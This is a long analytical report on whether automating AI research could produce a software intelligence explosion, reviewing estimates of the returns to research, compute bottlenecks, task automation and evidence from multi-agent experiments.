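The software loop is sensitive to small changes in r too, but mostly in the long run. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, the first five doublings take about 27 months if r is 1.1 and about 35 months if r is 0.9. A forecaster who can't tell whether r is above or below 1 could still predict the first few years reasonably well.

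### The argument for a fast takeoff

An r above 1 is not enough to make takeoff fast. The full argument has six premises:

1. The idea production equation describes AI research, even when research effort grows very quickly.
2. AI labour can substitute for human labour in that research.
3. The returns to research, r, exceed 1.
4. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.
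5. The generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop from one AI system to its improved successor, can keep getting shorter.
6. Any ceiling on software progress is far above the present level.

If all six are true, automating AI research would compress years of progress into months. If the returns to research are too low but the other five hold, the initial speed-up fades. If the only problem is that the ceiling is closer than expected, progress accelerates and then stops early. A forecaster can therefore accept that r exceeds 1 and still expect a slow takeoff.

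The equation itself could fail at very high levels of effort, partly because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, as Chan and colleagues point out. Twenty million AI researchers might therefore achieve much less than the equation predicts, even if each were as good as a human expert. Epoch AI adds a parameter to the standard model to account for this sequential work.

### AI in place of human researchers

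The substitution L = CA assumes that people contribute nothing. While people still do some of the research, the feedback is weaker. Suppose AI and human researchers are interchangeable, so that total effort is H + CA, where H is a constant human workforce. If AI supplies a share s of that effort, a 1 percent rise in A increases total effort by only s percent. Progress then accelerates if sλ is greater than β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1/s.

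If AI supplies a quarter of all research effort, r must exceed 4 for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. If it supplies half, r must exceed 2. The threshold approaches 1 as the human share approaches zero. The loop can therefore exist for some time without accelerating progress, then start to accelerate it as AI takes over more of the work.

According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. These figures measure completed work, not the share s. If AI takes over routine tasks first, 26 percent of the work might contribute less than 26 percent of the effective effort, and people also choose the projects and check the results.

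Current systems still fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take people hours or days. But they tentatively extrapolate that by the middle of 2028, AI systems will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months.

Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The formula with H + CA has no such limit, because more AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. If some tasks require people, more AI labour cannot fully make up for a shortage of people, and the feedback is weaker than the formula implies.

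### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Even if AI systems could attempt every research task, a large number of them together might not equal a few excellent researchers. The formula L = CA treats doubling the number of copies of an AI system as equivalent to making the system twice as good, so Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford applies directly to it.

A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, explained in the newsletter post *Does AI speed up research?*, shows how AI research effort could run into a limit. In the model, an AI agent is like a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot finds some apples that people have missed, but the returns diminish sharply once it has picked most of those within reach. Ten times as many robots of the same height would pick the low apples sooner but would not reach any higher ones. According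 to the post, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work.

The objection can also be a reason to think acceleration is more likely. If one excellent researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, improving the quality of researchers adds more to research than increasing their number by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues mention this as a reason the usual estimates of r might be too low.

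The threshold for accelerating progress depends on how effective labour changes with measured software progress. If effective labour is proportional to A^k instead of A, progress accelerates when kλ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1/k. If doubling A multiplies effective labour by 1.41, k is 0.5 and r must exceed 2. If doubling A triples effective labour, k is about 1.6 and r must exceed about 0.63. If AI systems never become more capable, k falls towards zero as they run out of ideas they can find, so no value of r is high enough.

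The value of k depends on the kind of software progress. Improvements in running efficiency produce more copies of the same system, and the objection applies to them in full. Improvements in training efficiency let a developer train a better system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to both kinds of efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable for training efficiency.

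In a 1985 afterword to the essay, Solomonoff similarly argued that a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would be much more than n times as productive, because human scientists exchange ideas through slow speech, while the parts of a single machine can share all their information. Matching the whole computer science community might therefore take a machine several times smaller than the essay had estimated.

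Ord points out that a model in which A measures only efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Such a model may give a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and would presumably combine the two however worked best. But the bound holds only if the first automated researchers are good enough to find further improvements in efficiency. If they aren't, running more copies of them will not start the loop.

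Tadepalli deals with the objection by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that an AI system can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Running more copies of a system does not let it do tasks beyond its capability. Within a task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so writing better code with the same computing power counts as an efficiency gain. Tadepalli considers this assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

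In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the tasks that still need people limit research. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but the total amount of AI labour does not grow and the same chips have to do all of it. Each doubling of cumulative research must therefore more than double both the supply of AI labour and the amount of research that the human tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited.

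In the model, progress can accelerate even though people always keep some tasks, as long as the share they keep shrinks quickly enough. Software research would then have to keep extending what AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, as well as reducing the compute needed to run them.

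## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. That situation can't be observed yet, so economists estimate r from recent years, when people did most of the research. Most of their central estimates fall between 0.8 and 2. Because that range includes values on both sides of 1, whether the estimates predict acceleration depends heavily on the quality of the data.

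### Dividing one growth rate by another

As with chips, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, if both have been steady. In Tadepalli's baseline calculation, software efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research input by 0.86, so r is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the pace constant. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 96 percent as long as the one before, which would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

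The 0.86 figure is based on staff numbers. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points (2.3-fold) a year since it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff at AI laboratories grew by about 0.88 log points a year, according to Epoch AI's data.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the only one that measures the cost of running AI systems, since that cost determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. That estimate comes from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three measure the cost of training.

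| Evidence | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | Weight | r from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training an image-recognition model to a fixed performance, 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

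To measure the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the growth rates at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. The middle 95 percent of the resulting values of r lie between 0.45 and 2.52. If λ is 1, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and two-thirds as long at the top. In 56 percent of the draws r is above 1, though Tadepalli warns that such noisy data cannot support a precise probability. Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, but efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the draws.

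### Other published estimates

Researchers have calculated similar ratios for several kinds of software. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculated them for computer chess. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains in several areas of AI with growth in the number of researchers. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden adjusted an estimate for image recognition.

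| Source | Domain | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | Statistical estimate | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of AI | Efficiency growth over growth in researchers | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI software in general | Image-recognition estimate, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | Efficiency growth and paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
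| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | Efficiency growth and paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly language models | Efficiency growth over staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill's are 90 percent intervals from a statistical model, while Davidson and Houlden set theirs to run from a third of their central estimate to three times that estimate. Chan and colleagues' averages would add another central value, of about 1.4.

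Davidson and Houlden publish each step of their calculation, which makes the role of judgement unusually clear:

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
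| The scale of hardware is fixed, so researchers can't pick easy gains at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustment for capability affects the final estimate most. Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. If doubling training efficiency were worth only one doubling of researchers, every later figure would halve and the final estimate would be 0.6.

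Their 1.2 also differs from the other estimates in that it already includes a discount for AI labour being only one input to research, which they put at half of the total. Without this discount, their preferred values of λ and β (0.6 and 0.25) give an r of 2.4.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them share data. The estimates by Tadepalli, by Eth and Davidson, and by Davidson and Houlden all use Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition halves every nine months. An error in that figure would affect all three.

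The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also fitted a model to AI research. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by the economist Noah Smith, they conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That doesn't by itself put r below 1, since every estimate in the table also implies that ideas are getting harder to find.

### Measuring research effort

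A company's staff count leaves out researchers elsewhere whose work the company uses. OpenAI often builds on academic research, and Ho and Whitfill think the number of academic researchers has grown more slowly than staff at AI companies. Including academics would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Tadepalli cites one count in which research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing by that rate instead would give an r of about 4.4.

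Ho and Whitfill mention one reason not to go that far. Ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the biggest models.

Paper counts have a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models counts papers on language processing, but language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which draws heavily on work in computer vision. Counting all computer-vision papers too would include many that had no effect on language models.

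Computing power is a more serious problem. While AI companies were hiring, they were also buying chips, which let each researcher run more experiments. An analyst who divides efficiency growth by staff growth alone credits researchers with progress that came partly from the extra chips.

Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold, and staff by 0.85. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, and weight the two inputs by their shares of spending. By this measure, total input grew by about 1.15 log points a year. They put efficiency growth at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.29. The same correction would reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.80.

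The estimates fall further if the supply of chips stops growing, because AI labour is then the only input that grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide their estimates by three and put all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r only from 4 to 3 for the same problem. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Since those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, companies have never been able to do many more of these experiments.

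Uncounted help from AI tools creates an error in the same direction as uncounted chips. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research effort in the years the data cover. If AI had raised each researcher's output by 20 percent a year, total input would have grown by 1.04 log points instead of 0.86, and r would be 0.88.

### Measuring efficiency

Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year, a factor of 13. In the simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. The share of draws with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

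Rates of improvement also vary between tasks. Eth and Davidson report that training efficiency doubled every four to six months in machine translation, every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these analyses were rough and covered short periods. They also cite a study of algorithms outside AI, which found that almost half of the types examined had barely improved in decades. For language models, they settle on a doubling time of about six months. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that would make r about 1.6.

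#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods save little computing power in a small training run but a lot in a large one. A company that adopts such a method and then keeps enlarging its training runs will record rising efficiency for years, even if its researchers find nothing new.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli reports, tested how common this is. They retrained older types of language model with and without individual innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is about 0.09 log points a year, which is the figure in Tadepalli's average.

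With a fixed stock of chips, companies could no longer raise efficiency just by building larger training runs. If 0.09 were the right rate for that situation, r would be about 0.1 and progress would fade almost immediately. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company with an enormous fixed stock of chips could still discover new methods that work well at that scale. But the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and estimates of r from this period will be too high if they count gains from scale as gains from research.

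Davidson and Houlden make a milder correction, multiplying r by nine-sixteenths. This is the ratio of Epoch AI's doubling time for efficiency, nine months, to the 16 months OpenAI found for image recognition. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which should exclude gains that exist only at larger scales.

#### Training and running costs

Most of the data concern training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. Training and running costs can fall at different rates. If a better method halves the size of the model needed for a given performance, each copy costs half as much to run. Training costs fall to a quarter, because the smaller model needs half as much computation for each piece of data and half as much data. If all progress were of this type, an r based on training efficiency would be twice as high as one based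 on running efficiency.

Other methods reduce only the compute needed to run a model. In distillation, for example, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. Eth and Davidson expect these effects to roughly balance, so that training efficiency and running efficiency improve at similar rates.

Prices are a poor guide to algorithmic progress unless analysts adjust them. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers can also use more computing power in training to make a model cheaper to run, which lowers the price without better algorithms. The 1.17 in Tadepalli's average, a 3.2-fold gain each year, excludes the effect of better hardware but rests on few models.

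#### Short and mismatched periods

Tadepalli's figure for running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025, the staff growth figure starts in late 2022, and the training data go back to 2012. Dividing a rate from one period by a rate from another gives the right answer only if both rates were constant throughout.

Ho and Whitfill suggest that software progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When growth is speeding up, λn exceeds βg, so λ/β is higher than the measured ratio g/n. Using g/n to estimate r would then make r look too low, whereas uncounted computing power and AI labour make it look too high.

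### The NanoGPT speed records

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as fast as possible. The dataset and the required performance are fixed, so nobody can set a record by using a bigger model or better data.

Each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43 percent up to about the twelfth record, and by about 31 percent after that. The change coincided with the adoption of a faster way to compute attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to one another. Many later records came from smaller adjustments to settings and code.

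If every record had taken the same amount of work, these figures would correspond to an r of 0.80 at first and 0.53 later. Later records may well have taken more work, which would make r lower still. The dates of the records are too unevenly spaced to help much.

The contest shows how quickly returns can diminish when researchers keep working on one narrow problem at a fixed scale. Its r of 0.53 is for one small model and may not apply to AI research in general, because a researcher at an AI company who runs out of ideas can switch to a new source of data or a new kind of training, which contestants can't do.

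### What parallel AI agents add

Forecasters also need a value for λ to estimate the initial speed-up, and they mostly assume one. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and then halve it because labour is only one input. Doubling the number of AI researchers then makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, compared with 2.6 times as fast under Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40. A thousandfold increase makes progress about 8 times as fast with the first value and nearly 16,000 times as fast with the second. Epoch AI adds that better technology may also make it easier to use many researchers at once, and that forecasters need to know how quickly this happens.

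Experiments with groups of AI agents offer some direct evidence. In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed them and concluded that adding agents greatly increases speed, because they can work on many problems at once, but does much less to help a group solve harder problems. Naam had already argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

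With a constant λ of 0.1, each doubling of the pace of research would take 1,024 times as many researchers. Naam argues that the clearest evidence on larger groups shows even weaker returns, with performance either rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, or levelling off even sooner.

Logarithmic returns would seriously weaken the argument for a software intelligence explosion. If the pace of research is proportional to the natural logarithm of the number of agents, the effective λ is one divided by that logarithm, or about 0.22 for 100 agents and 0.07 for a million. With β at 0.25, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the feedback loop would weaken as the AI workforce grew, with r falling from about 0.9 for 100 agents to about 0.3 for a million.

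Naam also cites data from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. However, experiments need chips as well as labour, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra AI labour.

Agents do very well when a task divides into separate parts. OpenAI and its partners assigned thousands of agents to data on mouse brain cells, with each agent studying one genetic change. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, the agents finished in 32 minutes, and experts in a blind comparison preferred their reports to a single agent's 75 percent of the time. Naam would expect this result, since the agents were solving many separate problems.

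Harder problems are a better test of how much extra agents contribute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This shows what a large group can do, but to estimate λ, one would also have to know how far 1,000 agents would have got in the same time.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons on a smaller scale in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Some groups of agents shared results through a common folder, while others worked independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, communicating groups solved 8.0 percent of the puzzles and independent agents solved 4.6 percent. A communicating group did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with group size.

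The advantage of communication matters for λ mainly because it grows with group size, which makes the returns to adding agents diminish more slowly. If communication were always equivalent to quadrupling the number of agents, it would raise performance at every group size, but the returns to adding more agents would still be logarithmic. The experiments do not establish whether the advantage keeps growing with thousands or millions of agents.

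Park and colleagues also tested tasks closer to AI research. In one, four communicating agents shrank a handwritten-digit recognition program to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. But independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. Compressing a program gives instant feedback, whereas a researcher choosing between two directions for a new model may wait months to learn which was better.

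Older experiments may also underestimate what groups of agents can do, because models that weren't trained to work together may be bad at it. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and rewarding them for achieving goals together.

Others doubt that the number of agents is the main issue. In an introduction to Naam's survey, Smith questions how much its conclusion matters while individual models are improving so quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith summarises in a later essay, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current systems excel, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains that people have missed. Both points are consistent with Naam's finding about copies of a fixed model, but they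 imply that such experiments leave out part of the feedback loop, the improvement of the models themselves.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on historical data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One such experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Existing studies rely on published results, in which both usually changed at once. Researchers could train old and new algorithms on the same data, then change the data while keeping the algorithm fixed. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

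They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group discovers. This would address the main flaw in dividing efficiency growth by staff growth, because computing power would no longer rise along with the number of researchers. A further experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back less.

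One reader of their article replied that existing machine-learning research probably covers much of this. The reader would prefer to study what stops AI systems from doing particular research tasks, such as their need for large amounts of data or their inability to keep learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when AI could replace researchers, but they would not measure how much harder each further improvement is to find.

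The main practical obstacle is the cost of computing power. Testing whether an algorithm still works in the largest training runs requires enough computing power for such a run, and only a few companies have that much.

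## Experiment compute, unautomated tasks and hardware

The threshold of 1 for the returns to research, r, is based on a model in which labour is the only input. AI laboratories must also test ideas by training models, and for now they need people for part of the work. If experiments or people stay scarce while AI labour becomes plentiful, extra AI researchers may add little.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the computing power used to run AI researchers, to run experiments and to train the next model. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. A company can move chips from one use to another, but the gain is limited. If half of its chips run AI researchers and half run experiments, using all of them for experiments would only double the number of experiments.

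### Substituting labour for compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double while the price of computing power stays the same. To do the same research at the lowest cost, a company will use four times as much computing power per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

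F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is labour, and F is total research effort, which replaces L in the idea production equation. If both inputs start at 1, the weight γ (gamma) is compute's initial share of research spending. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

A laboratory that starts with one unit of each input and a γ of 0.5 has a research effort of 1. The table shows how that effort changes if AI labour increases and experiment compute does not.

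| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour only about doubles research effort, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With σ at 0.9, the limit is so high that a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort almost as much as it would with σ at 1.

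Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used here, they are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as it must when labour is the only input.
- If σ is 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ). With compute at half of research spending, the threshold is 2. With compute at two-thirds, it is 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three.
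- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. A constant human staff could then produce accelerating progress without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

These conditions describe the long run. Even if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate for some time, and the closer σ is to 1, the more AI labour can grow before acceleration stops. A 1 percent rise in labour raises research effort by labour's current share of the total, and progress accelerates as long as r times this share exceeds 1. With σ below 1, the share shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. If r is 3 and labour's share starts at one-half, acceleration stops when the share falls to one-third. That happens once AI labour has doubled if σ is 0.5, after a 16-fold increase if σ is 0.8, and after a 512-fold increase if σ is 0.9.

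### What AI companies' spending implies

Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu use this change to estimate σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. If compute replaces labour easily, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute as its relative price fell.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the business data firm PitchBook, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that each company always used a third as much for research as for training, a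 ratio that the technology news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

They estimate σ in two ways. The first treats all research compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rose.

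The estimates differ so much because the price of computing power and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, compute's share of spending rose. If the input is compute, which became cheaper, the rising share suggests that companies could substitute it for labour. If the input is full-scale experiments, which became more expensive, the rising share suggests that companies could not easily do without them.

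Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first rests on better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the result. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, and a value below 1 would imply a limit, though a distant one.

The second estimate has a more basic weakness. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed a lot.

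A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI software. If σ was zero and companies could run no more full-scale experiments in 2024 than in 2014, their research effort did not grow over that decade. Software progress should then have slowed markedly as ideas became harder to find. But in the efficiency estimates that Tadepalli averages, running costs fell at least as fast in 2024 and 2025 as training costs did between 2012 and 2023. Companies either learned to get more out of each full-scale experiment or made much of their progress without them.

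### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Laboratories can test many ideas on small models first. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over to the largest models, a laboratory can learn from a thousand experiments using the compute that one full-scale experiment would need. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model, but point out that a fixed ratio between small and full scale does not change the conditions for acceleration, because the number of useful experiments rises a thousandfold once and then stays constant while AI labour keeps growing. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

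More efficient training methods do not reduce the number of chips needed for a full-scale experiment either, because a laboratory that makes training twice as efficient will usually train a better model on the same chips.

Labour can also replace experiments through better design and selection. A team with plenty of AI researchers could analyse each proposal at length, run small tests and give large amounts of compute only to the most promising ideas. If one large experiment in ten now produces something useful, perfect selection would give ten times as many useful results from the same chips. To gain more than that, researchers would have to learn more from each experiment.

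Both replies make a large speed-up more plausible, because they imply a higher limit on what a fixed stock of chips can achieve. They are weaker evidence that progress could accelerate indefinitely.

### Tasks that still need people

Research also consists of many tasks, and σ can describe how well more output on one task makes up for less on another. Charles Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. When σ is below 1, the slowest tasks hold back total output however fast the others become, and economists call these tasks weak links.

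Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one-third for cognitive work. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5. Output would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

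The same formula applies to a research budget. If σ is 0.5 and AI became infinitely productive at tasks that take up half of the budget, research effort would double, just as it did with unlimited labour and fixed compute.

Jones and Tonetti also look for weak links in the past. In a preliminary version of their paper from March 2026, they estimate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950. American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between then and 2023, so most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. The estimate depends on when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

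The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work as before. In a laboratory, researchers can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Let α (alpha) be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let L now stand for human researchers only. With unlimited AI labour, research effort is then:

F = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, effort is four times what the human staff could achieve alone. It is 100 times as high if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and 10,000 times as high if it can do 99 percent. In the 90 percent case, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and total effort rises by another factor of ten because only a tenth of the tasks still take up people's time. Partial automation can therefore speed up research enormously, but only if it covers nearly all of the tasks and AI labour is abundant.

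Aghion and colleagues used this structure to show how automation affects long-run growth when σ is below 1. If the share of automated research tasks rises once and then stops, the number of human researchers still limits growth. Technology reaches a higher level, but growth eventually returns to its old rate, as it does after a one-off increase in the number of researchers.

If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 0.1 log points a year. A constant human staff then has the same effect as one that grows by 0.2 log points a year. This can sustain steady exponential growth without new researchers. Growth does not accelerate, because the pace of automation here does not depend on the level of technology.

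### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability and makes the pace of automation depend on the level of AI software, A. As A rises, the amount of work that a chip can do on automated tasks grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The supply of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

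Research effort then faces two limits. It cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. It also cannot exceed the level that the human-only tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited, which by the formula above grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows at the same rate as the slower-growing limit.

The growth rate of technology is δ F^λ A^(−β). Putting each limit in place of F gives an exponent on A of λη − β for the first and λμ/(1−σ) − β for the second. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive:

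λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

Dividing by the right-hand sides turns these into two measures of the returns to research:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Each time cumulative research doubles, AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency return) and the limit set by human tasks doubles r_C times (the capability return).

Suppose λ and β are both 1, η is 1.5 and σ is 0.5. The efficiency condition holds because each doubling of A multiplies AI labour by 2.8, while the next doubling takes twice as much research. If each doubling of A also removes 16 percent of the tasks that people still do, the limit those tasks impose rises only 1.4-fold, so progress eventually slows. If each doubling removes 41 percent of them, the limit rises 2.8-fold and progress can keep accelerating.

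#### Estimating the capability return

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than some threshold and none that are longer, and that this threshold grows at the same rate as the time horizon.

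The calculation also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution to the human completion times in METR's tests. On this fit, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The steps are:

| Step | Result (log points a year, except the last) |
|---|---|
| The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 | 1.93 |
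| Better software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth, and more training compute for the rest | 0.88 |
| Multiply by 1.31, from the distribution of task lengths, to get the rate at which human-only work shrinks | 1.16 |
| Divide by 1−σ, with σ at 0.61, to get the growth of the limit from human tasks | 2.97 |
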